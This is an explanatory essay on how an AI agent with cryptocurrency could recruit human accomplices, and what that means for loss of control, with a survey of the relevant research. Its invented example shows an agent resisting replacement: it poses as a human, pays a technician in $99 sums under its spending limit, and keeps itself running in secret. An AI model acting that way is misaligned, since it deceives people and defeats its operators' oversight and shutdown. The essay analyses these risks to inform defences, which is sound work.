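# How an AI system with money could get people to act for it, and what that means for loss of control

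## The scenario step by step

In AI safety research, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Much of the discussion of how this might happen concerns what a system could do inside computers, such as copying itself to another machine or disabling the software that monitors it. In another scenario, a system gets money, often cryptocurrency, and uses it, together with persuasion or deceit, to have people do physical things that it cannot do itself.

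*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) listed hiring people, both for physical labour and to guard hardware, among the ways a rogue AI could gain power. This idea predates the systems that might now attempt it. As of December 2026, nobody has documented a complete case of the scenario.

### An invented example

In this fictional case, a company runs an AI agent that orders supplies and pays small bills. An AI agent is an AI model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools (web, email, code, payments) so that it can work through many steps towards a goal. This one pays from a wallet, software that holds the secret keys needed to spend cryptocurrency. The wallet contains a few thousand dollars in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The agent can pay bills under a hundred dollars without asking anyone. One morning the company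 emails its staff that a newer model will replace the agent at the end of the month, and the agent can read that email.

Using a human name and a made-up job, the agent writes to a technician at the data centre that houses the company's computers. Over the next two weeks it asks for a few harmless favours and pays for each. Then it asks for a small physical act inside the building, which keeps a machine running that the company believes it has shut down. The technician takes the request for routine work, does it and gets paid. A month later the old model is still running on that machine and still has money.

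Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting a person to grant access or take an action by deceiving them, pressuring them or offering them something in return. Human criminals have long used it against companies.

How much control the company has lost depends on the definition used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, reserves "loss of control scenario" for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". One stray machine would hardly qualify, since an engineer who finds it can unplug it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with three degrees. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The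 example is a deviation on that scale, and it would become worse only if the system used the extra month to spread or to reach equipment that other people depend on.

The example is also a case of what researchers call active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight. In the passive kind, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer steer what happens. Only the active kind requires someone like the technician to act for the system, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control.

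### The five steps

The agent in the example needs five things to succeed: a motive, money, recruitment, a physical act and a lasting effect.

A formula from *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) helps in thinking about what stops each part of the scenario. It gives the chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given occasion as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt take effect. Training and instructions mostly lower *a*, while permissions, isolation and careful handling of passwords mostly lower *b*. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the surroundings let an out-of-scope act take effect. That share probably overstates how permissive surroundings are in general, because blocked attempts are less likely to appear in public reports. Still,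 it suggests examining an agent's surroundings as closely as the model itself.

Motive is the step that depends most on *a*. The agent has to take unsanctioned action, meaning something its operators neither asked for nor allowed, and keep at it for weeks. A stable tendency to behave this way counts as a motive, whether or not the system has feelings. The usual theoretical reason to expect such a tendency is that money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. The scenario would end here if training left no such tendency, or if the agent dependably stopped to consult a human. Some evidence suggests that design can affect whether an agent stops. In a benchmark that Bouke reviews, the tests contradicted the task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Adding an option to abort cut cheating from 54% to 9%. But cheating on a test is very different from resisting replacement, and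 the figure may not carry over.

The agent also needs money that it can pass to a stranger before its operators cut it off. In the example, the company supplied it. This is plausible, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the authority to start financial transactions among the permissions that affect how dangerous a deployment is. A spending limit would help, as would a wallet that needs a human's signature alongside the agent's. An agent starting without funds would also have to get past the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that financial firms use to identify their clients. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that cryptocurrency weakens such controls because no bank stands in the middle of a payment to halt or reverse it. They concede that the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money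 are still control points, and that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds.

Recruitment requires an insider, a person with authorised access to the organisation's premises, systems or staff, who answers the message and does what it asks. The insider need not know that the client is a machine. Marino and Juels point out that sellers of computing power may deal in good faith with an anonymous buyer that happens to be an AI agent, and the same is true of a technician. The obstacles to this step are mostly ordinary. The technician may ignore the message, report it, or work for an employer that forbids paid favours for outsiders. But if one person refuses, the agent can write to someone else.

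The agent depends on the technician to reach the right room, find the right machine and do the physical job correctly without a colleague asking questions. Locks, cameras, written work orders and a rule that two people must be present all make this harder, and they work the same way whether the instigator is a person or a program. The technician may also misunderstand the request and do nothing useful to the agent.

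The effect also has to last after the technician has been paid. A machine that nobody is supposed to be using draws power, produces network traffic and shows up in an inventory. If the company notices on the second day, the agent has gained only two days. To last longer, it would have to stay hidden, pay for further help, or move elsewhere. One recent review found only thin evidence on the last option. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found two studies of whether AI systems can replicate on their own, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

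### Why the steps multiply

Because all five steps have to succeed, the chance of the whole is a product:

P(scenario) = P(motive) × P(money | motive) × P(recruitment | motive, money) × P(act | the three before) × P(lasting effect | the four before)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance of a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends breaking harmful scenarios down in this way. If every factor is 50%, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one factor is 1%, the product cannot exceed 1%, and with the other four at 50% it is about 1 in 1,600. A defender therefore doesn't need a strong barrier at every step, because one that nearly always holds lowers the risk more than five that each hold half the time.

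The 50% figures are placeholders, and nobody has measured the real values. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for eight properties, including persuasion and self-preservation, but did not model how the properties combine. Their overall verdict, "weakly plausible", is a description of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

The five steps are probably not independent, because a more capable system is likely to do better at several of them. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can therefore make the overall chance look too low. Suppose half of all systems are weak and get through any step 10% of the time, while the other half are strong and get through 90% of the time. Averaged over all systems, each step succeeds half the time. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting through all five would be about 3%, but here it is about 30%. A system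 that succeeds at the first step is more likely to be a strong one, so its chance of success at the second is 82% rather than 50%. If it succeeds there too, its chance at the third is 89%.

AI abilities seem to rise together. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between benchmarks from different categories, it was still 0.68. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variance in leading models' scores. These results concern skill, so they are relevant to handling money and recruiting people, much less relevant to motive, and irrelevant to a data centre's physical security. The five steps are therefore only partly linked.

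Even with this complication, the whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step, so a 1% chance at one step still limits the whole to 1%. But the 1% estimate may be too low, because a safeguard that stops 99 of 100 attempts by ordinary systems may stop fewer by a system capable enough to have completed the earlier steps. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If a single deployed agent had a 1% chance of completing the whole scenario, a hundred such agents acting independently would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

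Some people distrust the method altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that people who reason this way don't update their estimates for later stages to reflect success at the earlier ones, and that they overlook other routes to the same result. He says they also avoid probabilities near 100%, so a longer list of stages always yields a smaller answer. His post also criticized estimates by Jeff Kaufman, who replied that they already assumed the earlier stages had succeeded. Kaufman wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy.

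The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities of his premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), accepts most of these dangers but adds that using fewer premises can hide how many conditions must hold. That seems correct for the data-centre case, which needs all five steps. The objection about other routes is more serious, because the agent might have copied itself over the network without a technician, or persuaded the technician to help without payment. A low product of the five steps' probabilities would be reassuring about paid accomplices but would not settle the overall risk of loss of control.

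### Two cases that look similar

A criminal may use an AI system to plan a crime, write to possible helpers and pay them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a study of criminal law, distinguishes this "criminal user" from the "misaligned agent", which commits a crime that its user never wanted. A criminal user's case doesn't involve loss of control in the sense used here, because the system does what its user wants. Such a case can show that software is able to recruit people, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system would have a motive of its own to do so.

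An agent may also hire people because its owner told it to. In February 2026, an agent posted a job on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people, asking someone to meet its owner at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The agent was acting on its owner's behalf, so hiring someone for the job would not have involved any loss of control.

It isn't always clear whether a user has sanctioned an agent's actions. In one of Krook's hypothetical cases, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to found the company and run the meetings. The user set the goal but neither asked for the scheme nor allowed it, so it counts as unsanctioned action. The case shows that the motive step does not require a system with a secret purpose of its own.

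### Approvers and accomplices

People can play two roles in the scenario. An approver is a person whose consent an AI system needs before its action takes effect. An accomplice is a person who carries out an act for the system. A knowing accomplice understands what the act is for. The technician does not, and so is an unwitting accomplice. The system can keep its accomplices unwitting by dividing a plan into errands that each look harmless. English law calls a person used in this way an "innocent agent".

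The safeguard known as the human in the loop relies on approvers, people who must approve an AI system's action or who can stop it. Approvers can fail because they are careless or because they are deceived. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions, and Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents could deceive people into approving payments without checking them. In both cases, the system still has to get past someone whose job includes refusing requests.

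Money matters for oversight because it lets a system get help from people who were never asked to approve anything. Nobody told the technician that the company had decided to retire a model, or that a small favour might undo that decision. The company could have required someone to sign off on every payment from the wallet, but the sums were under a hundred dollars, and it had decided that those were not worth anyone's time.

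## Theoretical arguments for and against the scenario

Well before any AI model could operate a wallet, writers on AI risk described machines that raise money and hire people. Most of this writing is about the machines' motives and how software could get anything done in the physical world. It consists of arguments and invented cases.

### Why almost any goal could lead to money

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. In a conference talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system broadly, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so such a system will try to get more of them unless something in its goal counts against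 doing so.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added money to his example of a robot that only wants to win at chess, arguing that the robot would benefit from funds for "buying chess books and hiring chess tutors". The idea of an AI hiring people was therefore in the theory early on, in a harmless form. In the same passage, the robot also breaks into computers and robs banks, because its goal gives no weight to anything except chess. The argument depends heavily on that premise, since a robot that also cared about the law would have the same use for money but fewer ways of getting it. Omohundro proposed building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

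Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading. People don't normally have a drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. An AI system could likewise seek money because it is useful, without having a drive to acquire it.

Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, improve an agent's chances of success across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there really are 32, provided that the checking does not interfere with that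 goal.

Most agents have to give something up to gather resources. Bostrom's boldest conclusions concern a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that has no serious rivals and can gather resources easily. Bostrom writes that agents who can't do so easily may often find the investment not worth making, and that powerful competitors complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. An agent with little money is in this weaker position. Money is useful to it because people control the things it needs, and those people may notice what it is doing. Under the theory, such an agent has a reason to get money but also, if discovery is likely, a reason not to.

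Money fits the usual definition of power in this literature, which is roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Bales uses money as an example in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, but cautions that more work is needed to establish that humans are likely to end up radically disempowered.

### How people became the bridge to the physical world

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether an AI confined to a computer could talk its way out. As The Spectator describes it, a person played the AI over a chat program and had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them. Even so, at least two let it out. The danger was imaginary, so the result is weak evidence about what gatekeepers would do in a real job. But the experiment made persuasion central to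 the discussion long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives money and persuasion separate roles in an AI takeover. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. Among them, social manipulation would help it escape and win support, hacking would let it steal money and hardware, and economic productivity would earn it money to spend on the takeover. The AI would use such abilities while preparing covertly and pretending to be friendly. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so the argument doesn't directly apply to an AI that is merely good at a task such as writing emails.

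In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had the computers to train the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

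An obvious objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the systems would win over human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, which might make it hard for the authorities to detect what was going on. For other purchases, the systems might not need allies. A footnote describes an AI making deals with willing people by signing an agreement digitally and paying by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

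The essay assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". Karnofsky explicitly puts off the question of why they would, so the essay bears on money, recruitment and lasting effect, but not on motive. It also assumes cooperation on an enormous scale. Only a shorter variant resembles the data-centre case. In it, a single AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few people and starts making money. From outside, the operation looks like a group of humans renting computers to trade on financial markets.

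Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supply the motive that Karnofsky set aside. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that loss of control is the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave two central premises, that AI systems "don't care about you at all" and that they use the world's resources for their own ends. If both hold, he said, people tend to die as a side effect. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the same idea on a smaller scale. The book's middle section tells a story of how this might happen, which the two present only as an example, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

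Their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, covers the technician's part in the plot. They argue that an AI that can reach users or the internet isn't confined to its owner's servers, because it can get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also point out that many users demanded the return of GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to recruit anyone. In another example, an AI model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Both cases suggest that software can get many people to act, but neither involved anyone doing a risky favour at work for a stranger.

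### METR's model of rogue replication

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a three-stage model of rogue replication: AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, they buy computing power to run more copies of themselves, and the copies evade attempts to shut them down. For the first stage, METR considered business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. It estimated that agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

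The calculation multiplies the size of a market by the share that agents would capture. A 5% share is worth at least $200 million a year only if the whole market is worth at least $4 billion. The share is the weaker input, because it assumes that agents could compete with experienced human fraudsters. However, the data-centre scenario needs far less money. Agents that captured a hundredth of that share, or 0.05% of the market, would still take in $2 million a year, and the agent in the invented example had only a few thousand dollars.

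Income alone would not make a population of agents grow. Suppose that each copy earns *r* a year and costs *c* a year to run, and that it spends everything it earns on computing power for the next year. Suppose also that defenders shut down a fraction *d* of the copies each year and seize their earnings. In this simplified version of the reasoning, the population changes each year by a factor of

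(1 − *d*) × *r* / *c*

and grows only if the result is above 1. If copies earn twice what they cost, the population shrinks once defenders catch more than half of them a year. Doubling the share that survives has the same effect as doubling income. Human accomplices could therefore be worth more to such agents for keeping machines running than for bringing in money.

METR has given this threat lower priority than others. Its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, deals with rogue deployments inside AI companies, where a system could use its developer's computers without paying for them.

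### Objections and replies

Defenders may find it easier to stop an AI system from buying computing power than to stop it from committing fraud. The victims of fraud are scattered across thousands of firms, while a company that rents out servers keeps customer records and can turn the machines off. Karnofsky replies that an AI could impersonate a customer, since renting a server rarely requires anyone to appear in person, or could have a human ally rent it. Stricter identity checks would make impersonation harder but would do less to stop a real person using real documents. They would also make recruitment harder, because the AI would have to find such a person and keep them loyal for as long as it needed the server.

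Another objection is that a system able to do all this would not need people. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. Their supplement suggests that a capable AI could take over robots, and that a superintelligence might need no more than a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory. According to The Spectator, their book holds that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a listener made the opposite objection, saying that the AI relies on humans to act for it even in Yudkowsky's own doomsday story, and that this is a large hole in his reasoning.

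Both complaints can be right about different periods. Hired help matters while AI systems can recruit people but still need them. Nobody knows how long that period will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep running and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never come. If it never comes, any AI system trying to keep itself running would always need human help. That would give people lasting leverage over it, but it would also give the system a permanent reason to recruit them.

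The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis, whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared gave no animal such control, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. This objection is stronger against Bostrom's takeover scenario than against the data-centre case, where the AI needs only the abilities of a competent human swindler.

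Another criticism is that an AI would not necessarily seek money just because money is useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on an imagined agent whose basic desires are drawn at random. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or keep more options open later. But he finds no better than even odds that it will choose to acquire resources or to promote its own survival.

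A small example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an agent with random desires chooses once between a world in which it has money and a world in which it doesn't. It is equally likely to prefer either, so the chance that it takes the money is 50%. Now suppose that taking the money leads to a second choice among three outcomes, while refusing it leads to a single fixed outcome. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that it takes the money rises to 75%. Critics of Gallow say that instrumental convergence was always about the second case, because the thesis concerns getting into a better position for later. They also say that Gallow's models lack actions resembling the ones on Bostrom's list.

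The critics have a point about money, which is useful mainly because it keeps options open. But the 75% figure assumes that the agent can take the money without consequences. If the company would notice the theft and shut the agent down, taking the money could leave it with fewer options than refusing. Developers also shape a commercial AI model's desires through training rather than drawing them at random, and training could create or suppress a tendency to seek resources. 80,000 Hours offers training as an explanation for rogue deployments, because developers reward models for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find, or at least for appearing to have solved them. In METR's 2026 tests, agents often tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. An agent with that habit might go after money because it was stuck on an assignment, without any long-term plan.

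In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that an AI system's abilities would be enough to give it power. They argue that what a system can do in the world depends on the access people give it, and that organisations hand over consequential tasks slowly. A firm tries a system on small tasks first, so it should discover that the system pursues its goals recklessly before giving it control of anything important. On this view, the hundred-dollar limit in the invented example is an ordinary safeguard that worked as intended, and the company's mistake was to stop monitoring what the system did below that limit.

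Critics reply that Narayanan and Kapoor have the most cautious organisations in mind. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an update. The company briefly took it down, and huge numbers of people went on asking it questions once it returned. The episode is good evidence that some firms deploy quickly and that scandal doesn't stop people using a product, but it is poor evidence about access to payments and locked buildings, because banks and security guards apply their own rules.

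Karnofsky also argues that trying AI systems out on small matters first would prove little, because the systems in the essay mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. The difficulty with this argument is that good and bad behaviour then both fit the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It applies less to the data-centre scenario than to a story of global takeover, because people can test separately whether agents seek money or write to strangers.

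### Paying AI systems to cooperate

If money is useful for almost any goal, people could offer it to AI systems in exchange for good behaviour. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI systems should have the right to own property and make contracts, as companies do, whether or not they are conscious. A system that is itself property has no lawful way to pursue a goal its owner doesn't share. "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one," Salib told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, sets out the legal case. In the invented example, the agent that reads about its own replacement has nothing to lose by acting against the company, whereas an agent with its own savings would risk losing them.

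*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the narrower proposal that developers strike deals with systems that secretly work against them but have less than a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such a system expects to be replaced by a more capable successor that may not share its goals. Its alternatives to a deal are therefore poor, though they include influencing employees and working with spies, which are both forms of the recruitment step. Under a deal, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knew about. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation with a duty to promote the system's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept to the deal.

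The price depends on the system's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, begins with a misaligned AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount and gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Nothing less than half the universe would buy it off. Forethought's proposal is to train systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, using the utility function

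*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures how strongly it avoids risk. However large *w* becomes, *u* never exceeds 1, so owning the universe is worth hardly more to the system than owning a few hundred dollars if α is 0.01.

Let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and *q* the chance, in the system's estimation, that people will really pay. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, and so does a broken promise. Rebellion then has an expected utility of about *p*, and an offer of *x* dollars has an expected utility of *q*(1 − e^(−α*x*)). The system prefers the offer when

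*x* > −ln(1 − *p*/*q*) / α

With *p* at 50%, *q* at 51% and α at 0.01, the answer is about $394. If the system values later payments 10% less for each year of delay, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to it. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would be enough. The method also tolerates error in α. A system 10,000 times less averse to risk would cost about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which *Risk-Averse AIs* treats as affordable for a very capable worker.

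But when *q* is no higher than *p*, no payment works. A system nearly certain of victory would rebel, as Forethought acknowledges. A modest scheme with good odds raises the same difficulty. Suppose the system with α at 0.01, which is 51% sure of being paid, has a plan with a 90% chance of bringing in the equivalent of $100. The plan has an expected utility of 0.57, while that of an honest payment can't exceed 0.51, whatever its size. Paying AI systems may therefore do more to prevent an attempt to seize the world than to prevent a quiet arrangement with one technician. Greater trust would change the result, because a system 95% sure of its $394 would get an expected utility of 0.93 from cooperating.

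Trust is hard to establish because researchers regularly deceive AI models to test them. A model that has learned this has reason to treat an offer as another test, especially if the offer rewards it for confessing. Redwood Research regards making credible promises as the main obstacle and suggests building a record of deals that people have honoured. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood and two colleagues propose that companies mark genuine offers with a tag they never attach to a lie, and compensate models they have deceived in safety tests.

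It is also unclear whether money motivates AI systems. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, told Transformer that a system's inner experience doesn't matter as long as it responds to incentives. But there is little evidence that AI systems respond to money. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving the experimenters, and in one version they added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. However, the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

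A badly designed reward could also create the behaviour it was meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 payment for each piece of evidence that a system has schemed in the past, which a system might take as a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Wages supply the second step of the scenario. Ten cents a day would be too little to tempt a technician, but *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every running copy, and a million copies that pooled their wages would have $100,000 a day. Forethought would vet what the systems buy. Under Redwood's plan, the foundation's trustees would hold the money and refuse harmful purchases, so the system would never hold money directly. Full property rights of the kind Salib favours would remove that check, unless the law replaced it.

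## Technical and legal analysis of AI agents that hold money and hire people

An AI agent does not need the property rights that Salib proposes in order to spend money. A bank pays out on the instructions of an account holder, who must be a person or an organisation. But a cryptocurrency network checks only that a payment carries a valid digital signature, which software can produce as easily as a person can.

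### Keys, wallets and contracts

Cryptocurrency consists of entries in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. The ledger assigns each amount to an address, a string of characters with no name attached. Moving the money requires a digital signature made with the secret key for that address. Anyone with a copy of the key has as much control over the money as its owner.

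What an agent can do therefore depends on who keeps the key. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines an unhosted wallet as one whose user has exclusive control of the keys (*Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets*, 2026). An agent with such a wallet can send transfers to the network without going through a company. In a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange keeps the key and signs transfers at the customer's request, so it can refuse to sign. A multi-signature wallet requires signatures from several keys to release money, so an agent's owner can keep one of them.

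The strength of a spending limit depends on what enforces it. A limit in the agent's instructions holds only while the agent obeys them. If the custodian's software applies the limit, the agent would have to deceive the custodian or break into its systems to exceed it. The invented company's hundred-dollar limit is also weak because it applies to each payment rather than to the total. The agent could send the technician $99 a day for a month, almost $3,000, without reaching it. A monthly cap of $500 would stop the agent after five of these payments.

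The key to an ordinary address is permanent, so the company cannot recover an unhosted wallet by changing a password. If the agent has copied the key, the company must move the money before the agent does. An agent could also generate its own key without anyone's permission, though the new wallet would be empty.

Opening a bank account is harder because the customer must have legal personality (the standing in law to own property and make contracts) and pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can only use someone else's account. Marino and Juels list several products that let agents buy things for consumers this way. The bank can then trace the payments to a known customer, block the account, and often reverse a mistaken transfer.

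A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out when set conditions are met. Two strangers can use one instead of a trusted middleman. The buyer puts in the money, and the program releases it to the seller on proof of delivery. Usually nobody, including the author, can change the program once it is on the blockchain. The program cannot directly access information outside the blockchain, so it relies on a service called an oracle to supply facts such as whether a parcel has arrived.

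The most widely deployed payment system for agents, x402, is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-neglected code in the web's basic protocol. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can use it to pay without a human taking part. The agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a dataset, and the site replies with the code and its payment terms. The agent signs an authorisation for the amount due, usually in the stablecoin USDC. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

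Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million such payments on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each, and most were not trade in the ordinary sense. In 21% of them, money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and in another 64% it moved within a cluster of linked wallets. An operator can inflate the count almost for free because facilitators cover the fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $356,000. These findings weaken the case of enthusiasts who cite hundreds of millions of such payments as proof that an economy of AI agents has arrived.

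Genuine trade came to between $187,861, the sum shown to have reached services the researchers could name, and $20.3 million. Only 249 of the 811 recipients in the main catalogue of sellers had ever earned $10 or more. An agent trying to support itself by selling services to other agents would have found very few customers. These figures are much weaker evidence about an agent's ability to pay people, since x402 is mainly a way of buying data and computing services.

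They also can't show how many of the payers were AI agents, because the ledger doesn't record who controls a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised the same way. An investigator looking only at the ledger could not tell that the technician's client was a machine.

### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

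Marino and Juels argue that these features of cryptocurrency create "categorically new vectors of AI harm", which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Like Krook, they use a pyramid scheme as their running example. In their version, the agent's operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches the scheme as a smart contract.

Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that nobody can easily stop what the agent does on a blockchain or undo it later. The contract in the example may keep taking money from victims after someone shuts the agent down. Honest mistakes are just as permanent. Marino and Juels mention an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

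The agent is anonymous because the addresses have no names attached. Investigators may be unable to trace the pyramid scheme to the agent that wrote it, and so unable to stop the agent from writing another. They may not realise that an AI was involved. Marino and Juels add that nobody would then know how common such schemes were or how much effort to put into preventing them.

Automaticity could make it easier to recruit people for criminal work. Someone who takes on such work can't go to court if the client doesn't pay, and criminals tend not to trust one another. A smart contract removes the need for trust because it pays automatically once its conditions are met. In the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then uses a smart contract to offer a bounty for killing them, and the offer could remain open after the agent is gone.

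This argument is weaker in the data-centre case. A contract can confirm a fact that is already on the blockchain, but it can't confirm what a technician did in a locked room without an oracle that both sides trust, and the oracle's operator would be a potential witness. The invented agent instead built trust by asking for small favours first and paying promptly.

Marino and Juels propose studying several remedies, starting with developers testing all agents before release for the ability to use cryptocurrency. This would include agents that nobody plans to give any, since an agent might work out on its own how to use it. They also suggest multi-signature wallets, reversible transactions, kill switches for contracts and monitoring of wallets known to belong to agents. Platforms could require proof of a human's approval, such as a fingerprint, for unusual payments.

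Many of these remedies work only on wallets that someone has set up carefully. An agent that generates its own key has no reason to give a human a second one. The remaining defences are then the public ledger, stablecoin issuers and exchanges, which the agent does not control.

### Tracing, freezing and identity checks

Anyone can read the ledgers of Bitcoin and most other blockchains, and the records are permanent. In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that within days the analytics firm Elliptic had followed the money through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains. Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made any of the decisions, so the case is evidence about tracing human thieves.

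Tracing money is easier than recovering it. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that, as of 22 November, about $2.85 billion (44% of the total) was frozen and $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack. The thieves had put another $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that pool many people's money to obscure whose is whose. Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

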